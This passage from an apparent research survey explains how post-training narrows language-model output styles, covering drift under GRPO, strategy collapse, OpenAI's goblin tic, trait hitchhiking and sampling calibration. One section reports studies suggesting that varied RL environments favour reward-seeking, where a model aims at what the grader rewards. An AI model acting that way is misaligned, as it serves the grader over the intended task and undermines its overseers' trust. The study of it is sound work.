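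When an update favors one style by chance, that style becomes a little more likely in the next batch. Without a KL penalty or a similar term, nothing counteracts this change, so each style's share of the answers drifts randomly. Biologists call this process genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population by chance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates that the random fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group size (the number of answers sampled per prompt), so quadrupling the group size halves them.

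Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated this with 12 possible answers, eight of which were correct and belonged to three strategies. They counted a run as settled when one answer had at least 75% of the probability and one strategy had at least 90%. With batches of 16, GRPO typically settled after about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, no run had settled by 5,000 steps. The simulation used only five random seeds, but the slower settling with larger batches agrees with the theory.

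Under pure drift, a style's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share, so lists would take over in 70% of training runs and prose in the other 30%. Averaged over many runs, the proportions would still be 70:30, even though each finished model would use only one style. Similarly, the robots each pushed a block in one direction.

This kind of drift also slows as mistakes become rare. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, none is above average and GRPO makes no update. A reward model, by contrast, almost never gives two answers identical scores, so training on its scores keeps producing updates and adding noise.

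Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict different effects from other training methods. They expect STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, to collapse quickly onto whichever correct answer is already most probable. This prediction depends heavily on how they model the updates, because a model that exactly matched a large sample of its own correct answers would keep their proportions. They also predict that DPO evens out the probabilities of equally good answers. But Karouzos and colleagues found that the Instruct version of Olmo 3 lost the most diversity during its DPO stage. The two results are compatible if the comparisons used in that stage favoured some kinds of answers over others.

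### What happens to trained models

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random whole number that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally as long as the format was right. They repeated ordinary KL-penalised training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

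The best policy would have kept the starting ratio between two equally rewarded answers, so a lopsided starting model could explain some of these results. It can't explain the runs in which the model came to favour the number that started out less likely, because the best policy never reverses that order. Those runs suggest drift or chance during training. GX-Chen and colleagues also cite *Echo Chamber*, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, as evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of formats a model uses. Its subtitle describes the effect as amplifying behaviours learned in pretraining.

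The same team found a much smaller change when they used a real reward model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat prompts with two common methods, GRPO and RLOO, then tested it on open-ended questions.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 |

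The wording became more varied and the meaning somewhat less varied, while the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed. If training had reached the best policy for a small β, the model would have given nearly the same answer every time. In practice, training stops long before that point, so the formula predicts the direction in which training pushes the model better than it predicts the final result.

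Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. The policy reached both early in training, but under GRPO almost 100% of its runs eventually ended at the destination with more paths, even with a term that encouraged random exploration. A writing style that the model can begin or phrase in many ways could have a similar advantage, because each successful version adds to the style's total reinforcement.

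They also trained Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, on puzzles with several valid solutions. After GRPO training with a KL penalty, samples from the model covered 16% of the valid solutions for problems about cause and effect, 32% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes and 10% for logical expressions. Training with a corrected reward raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%, so the model could find most of the solutions it had missed in the last two kinds of puzzle. The figures don't show how many solutions the model would have found before either kind of training.

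### The loss of whole strategies

Sometimes the narrowing goes far enough to damage performance. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of the answer rather than from a reward model. They used five training methods, two of which penalised moving away from a reference distribution. With all five, accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of competition maths problems, rose for a while and then fell abruptly.

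Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of different ways of solving a problem. They count two solutions as the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both respond similarly to updates from other solutions. On a set of maths problems, strategies defined this way largely matched methods that a person would recognise. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and the length of answers, training concentrates most of the probability on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across varied problems. On their account, accuracy collapses when training pushes the model below that minimum.

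Their third theorem is that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration if the best strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to β. The table of lists and prose shows the same effect. For lists to rise from 70% to 99%, their lead has to be about 3.75 times β, so a lead of 0.04 is enough at β = 0.01. The theorem doesn't apply to strategies with equal rewards, because they have no lead.

The study is limited evidence about equally good styles because some methods of solving a maths problem succeed more often than others, and training should favour those. The collapse may therefore begin with a justified preference that goes too far. A checker that grades only the final answer does not directly reward writing the solution as a list, but a layout could still spread if it happened to accompany a more successful method.

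The finding most relevant to style is that the alternative strategies became harder to obtain as training went on, even when the researchers prompted the models for them. In the terms used for lists and prose, the dominant strategy was moving from amplified towards required.

Reinforcement learning doesn't routinely cause such a collapse. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues measured, it changed the diversity of meaning far less than some of the SFT and DPO stages did. Those models were built for release, so their developers had good reason to stop training before accuracy fell, whereas Huang and colleagues deliberately continued until it did. The length of training may explain much of the difference, but the two studies also used different models and measured different kinds of variety.

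## How a rewarded style spreads to other settings and later models

Reinforcement learning can make a style more common on the prompts where it earns a high score. The style can also appear on prompts where nobody rewarded it, and a later model can learn it from the earlier model's answers. The best-documented case involves mentions of goblins by OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which nobody found especially alarming at the time.

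The words became much more frequent with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and a second investigation found most of them in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy worked through standing instructions to the model, which included "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Its answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

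The instructions partly explained the playfulness, but not why mentions of goblins became more common from one release to the next. Staff therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no bearing on the score, that figure would have been about half. The figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, or whether the words themselves raised them, since answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout.

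OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. This would happen if training made creature metaphors more likely by the same factor everywhere. For example, rates of 1% with the instructions and 0.01% without them might triple to 3% and 0.03%. A firmer test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and check whether the mentions still rose, but OpenAI reports only the parallel trend.

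OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before staff found the cause, and its SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex against mentioning them. The habit's persistence is consistent with the idea that reused outputs passed it on to later models, although the old reward signal may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly.

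Goblin metaphors were concentrated in a small part of ChatGPT's use and were never a majority style, but they spread because a reward gave higher scores to answers that contained them. This complicates the view that the most common initial style prevails. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, a style that starts at 0.1% of answers reaches half of them once it scores about 6.9β higher than the alternatives, which is only 0.35 at β = 0.05.

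### How an unrewarded trait rises

A word can become more common even if the reward takes no account of it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over the model's answers. The factor ω is an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The last term covers traits whose measurement changes as the model changes, such as patterns in its internal activations. It is zero when the trait is the use of a word such as "goblin", because an answer that contains the word still contains it after the update.

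For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the equation reduces to

ΔT = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where p is the trait's current share, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for answers with and without it. If goblins appear in 1% of answers and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.5, the share rises by half a percentage point. It makes no difference whether the goblins earned the reward or merely appeared in answers that earned it for something else. Soubki and colleagues call the second case hitchhiking. If p is zero, the change is zero whatever the reward, so a style has to appear at least occasionally before training can spread it.

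Researchers tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. After 100 training updates, they tested the models on 512 questions where every suggestion was wrong. The models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong suggestions.

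A habit rewarded in training persisted where it could only do harm. The sums in the Price equation closely matched the measured changes, but this only checks the arithmetic. The equation can't predict the changes, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Following a suggestion is also a way of getting the answer, whereas a layout or a metaphor may not affect whether an answer is correct.

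A model that learns one habit can also pick up related ones. Besides goblins and gremlins, OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in subliminal learning, where a student model acquires a teacher model's preference from training data with no obvious connection to it. The preferences included four shades of red. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's preferences for the related shades rose together early in training, but red and scarlet later gained more than vermilion. A developer who looks only for the original habit could therefore miss most of what the student learned. It is less clear that the ogres and pigeons arose this way, because the Nerdy reward may have favoured them too.

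### The loop from one model to the next

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and developers then use the model's answers for SFT.

Suppose that a model puts a creature metaphor in 1% of its answers, and that developers sample 10,000 of them to train its successor.

1. **Reward.** A reward model scores the answers and tends to give those with creatures a higher score.
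2. **Selection.** The developers keep the best-scoring answers, which include 30% of those with creatures and 10% of the rest. That leaves 30 answers with creatures and 990 without.
3. **Reuse.** The 1,020 selected answers become SFT data, in which creatures now have a share of 2.9%.
4. **Retraining.** The new model copies that share exactly, and the developers repeat the process with its answers.

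Each round triples the ratio of answers with creatures to answers without. Selection causes all of this increase, so it happens even if SFT only reproduces the rate in its training data. The result depends heavily on how much of the data the previous model wrote. In the table, people write the rest and use creatures in 1% of their answers.

| Share of SFT data written by the previous model | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
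|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.9% | 21% | 71% | 100% |
| Half | 2.0% | 5.2% | 10% | 26% |
| A quarter | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

While the style is rare, each round multiplies its share by about three times the fraction of the data written by the model, and the human answers add a small amount. When the model writes half the data, the multiplier is about 1.5, and any multiplier above 1 makes the style grow quickly. If the multiplier is below 1, the human answers keep the style close to its original level. The same arithmetic applies to any feature that selection favours, including a particular language model's style when a reward model scores it higher.

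### Selection against a narrow standard

The share of human data in the table stays fixed. Developers may instead keep all their old data and add new outputs each round, so the original data make up a shrinking share of the total. Earlier theoretical work found that this prevents a model from losing variety, as long as the new outputs are an unselected sample. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that this protection is lost when the outputs are selected.

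The model is a bell-shaped distribution. In each round, it generates candidates, and a filter keeps the fraction closest to a target. The distribution's centre moves to the target and its variance shrinks to zero, even though the original data remain in the pool. The variance follows a power law, t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ is a positive number that reflects how strongly the filter narrows the candidates, so variety falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A filter that compared how-to answers with a reference set containing only lists could remove prose in this way, even if nobody judged prose to be worse.

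The experiments support the theorem only partly. The researchers trained image generators on three collections for ten rounds, keeping a quarter of the generated images each time. The standard filters compared generated images with reference images in which some categories were heavily over-represented. The researchers measured recall, which is how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones cover. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, three standard filters produced a recall of 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.48 for random selection. On the other two collections, the same filters did as well as random selection or better, so a skewed reference doesn't always reduce variety.

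Qiao and colleagues also tested filters that combined the references of ten separate data holders without sharing their raw images. The better of these had the highest recall on all three collections (0.58, 0.71 and 0.71). The broader standard helped even where the narrow one had done no worse than random selection.

### A model that teaches itself

Some developers shorten the loop to a single training run. In on-policy self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question, and a copy of the model that has been shown a correct answer supplies the token probabilities that the student should move towards. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the best policy for this method, with a KL penalty of strength β:

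π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( E[log(π₀(y | c)/π₀(y))] / (1 + β) )

π₀ is the starting model, c is the correct answer that the teacher sees, and the average runs over the possible choices of c. The expression inside the average measures how much more likely answer y becomes once the teacher has seen c. It takes the place of the reward in the formula for reinforcement learning. Two correct answers with equal rewards would keep their original ratio in that formula, but here the answer that more closely resembles the usual demonstration gains.

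Suppose lists and prose are equally correct and the model writes 70% lists, so 70% of the demonstrations are lists. A teacher that has seen a list writes lists 90% of the time, and one that has seen prose writes them 23% of the time. Averaged over the demonstrations, the teachers still write lists 70% of the time. But without a KL penalty, the best student writes them 76% of the time, because the objective averages the logarithms of the teachers' probabilities. In practice the teacher is usually a running average of the student, so the shift toward lists can repeat.

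To test this, Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a puzzle in which a model had to find a path through a graph. Several routes were valid, each passing through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with self-distillation and with GRPO, then counted the categories in 64 answers to each puzzle. The self-distilled model used the fewest categories and failed on a harder set of puzzles that required a range of routes. More varied demonstrations from another model didn't solve the problem. With ordinary SFT in the Olmo 3 models, by contrast, a wider range of sources was associated with more varied answers.

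The researchers also trained two larger models on science questions. Self-distillation raised average accuracy slightly for Qwen3-8B (72.7% against 71.9% for GRPO) and more for Olmo 3 7B (69.1% against 62.0%). But with 16 attempts per question, the models trained with GRPO more often gave at least one correct answer (83.6% against 78.7% for Qwen and 84.0% against 75.5% for Olmo). The questions were multiple choice, so some of GRPO's advantage may come from varied guesses. The puzzle results are better evidence about equally good styles because there the researchers counted different valid routes.

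### Training on many kinds of task

Developers increasingly train one model on many kinds of task at once. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, van der Weij and colleagues examine which traits this mixture favours. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they verified it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, where a model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that instead of the intended task.

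More varied training environments could favor strategies that work in all of them. In a simplified example, if 10,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one gets at most 1,000 chances of reinforcement. With 100 environments, it gets at most 100. A strategy that works everywhere gets 10,000 chances in both cases, provided that learning in one environment carries over to the others. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, reports that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. In that model, each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

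By this reasoning, a layout that graders slightly favour in every environment should spread more than one that helps with a single kind of problem. Goblins spread differently, because OpenAI rewarded them in one condition and shared learning apparently carried them to others. Varied training might even have weakened the effect of such a narrow reward.

Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader and another authority, such as its users, had different preferences. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found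 no such effect. The two studies used different models and training runs, and neither varied the number of environments while holding the amount of computing fixed, as a direct test of the prediction would require.

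## Testing whether a model treats a style as default or as requirement

To find out whether a model treats a style as required, testers have to ask for a different style and check whether the model can write it well. Low diversity alone isn't enough evidence, because a model that nearly always writes lists may still switch to good prose when a user asks.

### Four tests

The table assumes that people have already judged lists and prose equally good for ordinary how-to questions.

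| Test | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers at temperature 1 with no request about layout | Lists about as often as in the training data | matched |
| | Lists clearly more often than in the training data | amplified |
| Score the same content as a list and as prose | The list version scores higher on average | preferred |
| Ask for prose | Lists persist, or the prose is much worse than the lists | required |
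| Set tasks that lists fit badly | Lists persist | required |

Free sampling requires many answers. A model that writes lists 70% of the time will produce between 61 and 79 lists in about 95% of tests with 100 answers, so a count of 78 is compatible with simply matching a 70% share in the training data. With 1,000 answers, the range narrows to 67–73%. The training share must also come from similar prompts, because the share across all prompts can mislead, as it did with the lighthouse stories. Few companies publish their training data, so for most commercial models this test can show that answers concentrate on one style, but not whether training amplified that style.

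When testers ask for prose, they need to check its quality, because a model that writes only poor prose leaves its users little choice of style. But any extra instruction might lower quality. The constraints in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) could help to separate that effect from a dependence on bullets. Each adds a sentence or two to the prompt, and they range from bans on commas or the word "the" to an instruction to avoid bullets and write only in flowing prose. The model depends on bullets if its answers get worse only under the ban on bullets, but handles constraints badly in general if they get worse under all the bans.

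A model can pass one of the last two tests and fail the other. It might write prose whenever a user asks, but put bullet points in a letter of condolence if the user doesn't mention layout. One sentence from the user would fix that, so it is a milder fault than ignoring a request for prose.

### Alternatives that survive as options

The paper *Verbalized Sampling*, which proposed that typicality bias narrows models' answers, is named after a prompting method in which the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. A model that concentrates on its most likely answer will keep giving the same joke when asked for one, but the most likely answer to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set. In one of the paper's examples, five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same pun about a flat tyre, while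 the new prompt produced five different jokes.

The researchers collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task from commercial and open models. They scored diversity as the average difference in meaning between answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
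| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling therefore raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for five answers at once accounted for 59% of the gain for stories and 89% for jokes. But human judges found stories requested in fives barely more dissimilar than stories requested singly, rating them 2.76 and 2.74 on a four-point scale. They rated stories requested with probabilities 3.06.

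For factual questions with many correct answers, the probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests how much of a base model's variety is still available after training, using poems from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. After SFT and DPO, the model scored only 10.8 (23.8% of the base level) with direct requests, but about 30 (66.8%) with verbalized sampling. A different prompt therefore reversed most of the narrowing seen under direct requests, without further training. This is good evidence that the model doesn't treat its usual choices as required, at least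 for the content of poems. It doesn't show how often the model would choose each alternative by itself, because a model writing five poems in one reply can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them.

Asking for five answers at once lowered their quality, as judged by another language model, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

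### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Verbalized sampling relies on a model's knowledge of which answers are plausible and how likely each is. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested that knowledge separately from the model's ability to act on it. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

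On five such tasks, the researchers tried eight ways of requesting one answer at a time, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The average error, measured as total variation distance, stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for the probabilities, or for a list of example draws, reduced it to 0.03. However, these tasks included their target distributions, so the model could describe one by doing little more than repeating it. In a harder test, GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its average error was 0.22 when it described the distribution of answers, compared with 0.46 when it answered each question in the role of 100 different people.

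When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, GPT-4o answered B every time. It could give either answer, and the prompt determined which one it favoured, but it couldn't mix them. In the terms used for lists and prose, this is the most extreme form of amplification, with no sign of a requirement. Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some targets, the most likely answer led the next by 14 in log probability, so a 70:30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the maximum was 2.

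Post-training made the problem worse in the OLMo 2 models. The average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. When Jang and colleagues scaled the weight change from SFT, the error grew with the size of the change and reached 0.41 at 1.25 times its original size, which is fairly direct evidence that SFT itself was responsible. But the effect of post-training depends on the model and the target. On a 70:30 target, Llama 3.1 8B's error fell from 0.15 before instruction tuning to 0.02 after it, while Mistral 7B's rose from 0.03 to 0.30, the error of a model that always gives the likelier answer.

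A small model may not even be able to write out the right probabilities. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could usually identify the type of distribution a prompt specified and its parameters. Yet when told to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Verbalized sampling helped little because the probabilities the model wrote down were as wrong as its samples. The method's inventors also saw smaller gains in smaller models.

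### Training a model to sample correctly

Arabi and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model to sample correctly. The obvious reward would score a whole group of answers by how closely its proportions match the target. But every answer in a group would then get the same score, so GRPO would make no update. Their solution, the witness advantage, gives each answer its own reward:

Aᵢ = 2[q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)]

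Here xᵢ is the outcome of answer i, q(xᵢ) is that outcome's target probability, and p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is its share among the other answers in the group. Suppose the target is 70% lists and 30% prose, and a group of 64 answers contains 58 lists and 6 prose answers. For each list, 57 of the other 63 answers are also lists, so its reward is about 2(0.70 − 0.905), or −0.41. For each prose answer, 5 of the other 63 are also prose, so its reward is about 2(0.30 − 0.079), or +0.44. Training therefore makes prose more likely.

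On average, training on these rewards performs gradient descent on the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target. GRPO subtracts the group average, which slightly biases the model towards fewer outcomes. With groups of 64, this bias can shift the result by at most 1.6 percentage points if the model is flexible enough.

The researchers tested the methods on 100 distributions from families not used in training. They subtracted from each error the amount a perfect sampler would show by chance.

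| Method | Median error | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage removed 36% of the error without measurable harm to the model's other abilities. On opinion questions and draws from an urn, it removed 80% to 92% after training on similar prompts. It still removed 56% to 69% when the test prompts didn't state the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the context. Those prompts are closer to a how-to question, which doesn't specify what share of answers should be lists either. This version of the training lowered the general-knowledge score by 2.1 points.

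The method needs a limited set of outcomes that software can count. A developer could apply it to layout by labelling each answer as a list or prose, but would still have to choose the target share of each.

### A dialect that reward models score lower

The best-studied example for the scoring test is a dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into African American Language using rules for grammar and pronunciation. Then they scored both versions with 17 reward models.

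All 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream versions. The average differences ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which are moderate to large effects. The models' accuracy at telling the better answer from the worse one also fell by four percentage points on average.

On 2,365 pairs that people had written, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents, six reward models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. One reason for these mixed results may be that the reward models had to score the tweets without a prompt, which is not how developers use them. Another possible reason is that the automatic translations read less naturally. In earlier tests of the pronunciation rules, raters gave the output 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and some of the respellings look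 like typing errors. A reward model may have penalised awkward text as well as the dialect. The study therefore shows that reward models disfavour the translated text, but not yet that they disfavour the dialect as its speakers write it.

Mire and colleagues also varied the dialect of the prompt, which comes close to testing whether a style persists where it fits badly. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models still scored a mainstream reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. With a mainstream prompt, the range was 0.39 to 0.96, so the prompt's dialect made little difference.

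It isn't clear that a reply in mainstream English fits badly, though. The researchers cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Because the researchers tested reward models, their results also can't show whether an assistant would use the dialect when a user asked for it.

### Steering by example

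A user may also show a model the style they want, for instance by pasting in their own emails. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call the ability to adjust to such material in-context steerability. They gave models several examples from one source, such as a person's survey answers, and measured how well the models predicted the next one. They tested three base models and the instruction-tuned version of each.

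Accuracy was significantly lower after instruction tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in seven. On general ability tests that also included examples in the prompt, it was lower in two of 24 comparisons and higher in eight. So the instruction-tuned models could still learn a task from examples, but they were worse at adapting to a particular person or source.

Instruction tuning often hurt calibration more than accuracy. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma 3 12B predicted 42.1% correctly before tuning and 40.4% after it, but the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer (the geometric mean) fell from 22% to less than 2%. The model had become far too confident in its best guess. This looks more like amplification than a requirement. Most of the tasks concerned opinions and judgements, so they are indirect evidence about layout. Examples are also a weaker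 signal than an explicit request.

The researchers' remedy, which gives the paper its name, is to fine-tune a base model on sequences that each contain outputs from one source in random order. The model learns to use the earlier outputs to predict the later ones. In 15 multiple-choice comparisons on new sources, its accuracy matched the base model's in ten, was higher in three and lower in two. A developer can therefore teach a model to follow a format without losing much of this flexibility.

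### A habit that users could not switch off

*Sam Altman*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, reported that chatbots apparently could not avoid em dashes even when the prompt told them to, and that OpenAI had been unable to solve the problem. On 14 November 2025, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT now followed a ban on em dashes in its custom instructions, which are saved preferences that apply to all of a user's conversations. *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*, in Digital Trends, reported that a ban in an ordinary prompt might still not work.

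In Freeburg's trials, GPT-4.1 used more dashes when the prompt banned them than people did in eight published essays, which averaged 3.2 per thousand words. If its dashes under the ban fell at random, only about 2% of its thousand-word essays would contain none. It kept half of its usual dashes when asked for 5,000-word essays, compared with a third in the shorter ones. DeepSeek V3 kept 18% of its dashes in the shorter essays. Claude Opus 4.6 used no dashes under the ban, even in the longer essays, where it used 12.9 per thousand words without the ban.

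The em dash was therefore an ordinary default for Claude Opus 4.6 and partly a requirement for GPT-4.1. Claude complied perfectly with the ban, but its essays may still have been worse as a result, which Freeburg did not measure for either model.

A later OpenAI model had a much weaker default. With no instruction about style, GPT-5.4 used 1.4 em dashes per thousand words, compared with 10.6 for GPT-4.1. It used none under an explicit ban, but this is weaker evidence of obedience than Claude's result because GPT-5.4 used so few without the ban.

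## Telling a valid alternative from a mistake

The four tests assume that both styles are valid, but a developer who sees 30% of demonstrators doing something differently may not know whether it is a valid alternative or a mistake. Misjudging it does harm either way, since discarding a valid style narrows the model's range and giving extra weight to a mistake teaches the model to make it. The simplest rule is to trust the majority, and there is a good case for it.

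### The case for trusting frequency

Good answers tend to recur more often than any particular mistake, because mistakes can take many forms. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts on a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random errors in place of the rest. With greedy decoding, the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common.

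The same thing happens with human demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of online chess games. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose its most likely move. The paper proves that, in its setting, a model that samples at temperature 1 can't beat its best demonstrator, because its expected result is the average of the demonstrators' results. A low temperature works like a majority vote on each move and removes blunders that few players share.

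That vote would remove a valid minority style as readily as a mistake. The loss matters little in chess, where a player needs only one good move, but it matters to a user who wants prose.

Some behaviours are right because most people follow them. If 70% of drivers keep left, the other 30% are on the wrong side of the road however well they drive. Layout is mostly different, because a prose answer is no worse when other users receive lists. Matching the usual layout matters more when people read many answers side by side, as they do with entries in a manual.

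### Two explanations for the same counts

Suppose 100 demonstrators each write one answer, and 30 of the answers are prose. Perhaps 30% of demonstrators prefer prose, or perhaps everyone intends to write a list but 30% forget the formatting. Both explanations give each answer a 30% chance of being prose, so they predict the same data. Collecting a million more answers from new people would make the 30% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

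*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which disagreement persisted as people gave more ratings. This rules out a small sample as the cause, but it doesn't rule out mistakes, because a steady error rate would also make disagreement persist.

Counts become more informative if the developer knows how often people err. Suppose that 14 of 20 demonstrators descale a kettle with vinegar and six use lemon juice. If lemon juice were a mistake that each person made independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of seeing it at least six times would be

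P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.011

The sum runs from k = 6 to 20, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 20. If the 10% covered five equally likely mistakes, the chance of any one of them appearing six times would be about one in 100,000. Six matching deviations are therefore strong evidence against independent mistakes.

The result depends on the assumed error rate. At 30%, six or more deviations would occur 58% of the time. Even at 10%, a developer who checked 100 features would expect about one to show six or more deviations by chance.

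The calculation is even less reliable when people share training. Suppose six of the 20 took the same course, which had a 10% chance of teaching them a mistake. Each person still has a 10% chance of making an error, but six or more matching errors now occur about 10% of the time, nine times as often as before.

A majority of annotators can make the same mistake. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes 91 conversations on which most human annotators disagreed with most of the language models doing the same labelling task. It reports two systematic human errors. Annotators filed conversations under a related category instead of applying the definition they were given, and they flagged alarming wording, such as threats with no identifiable target, without following the definition's rules.

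### Repeated demonstrations and outcomes

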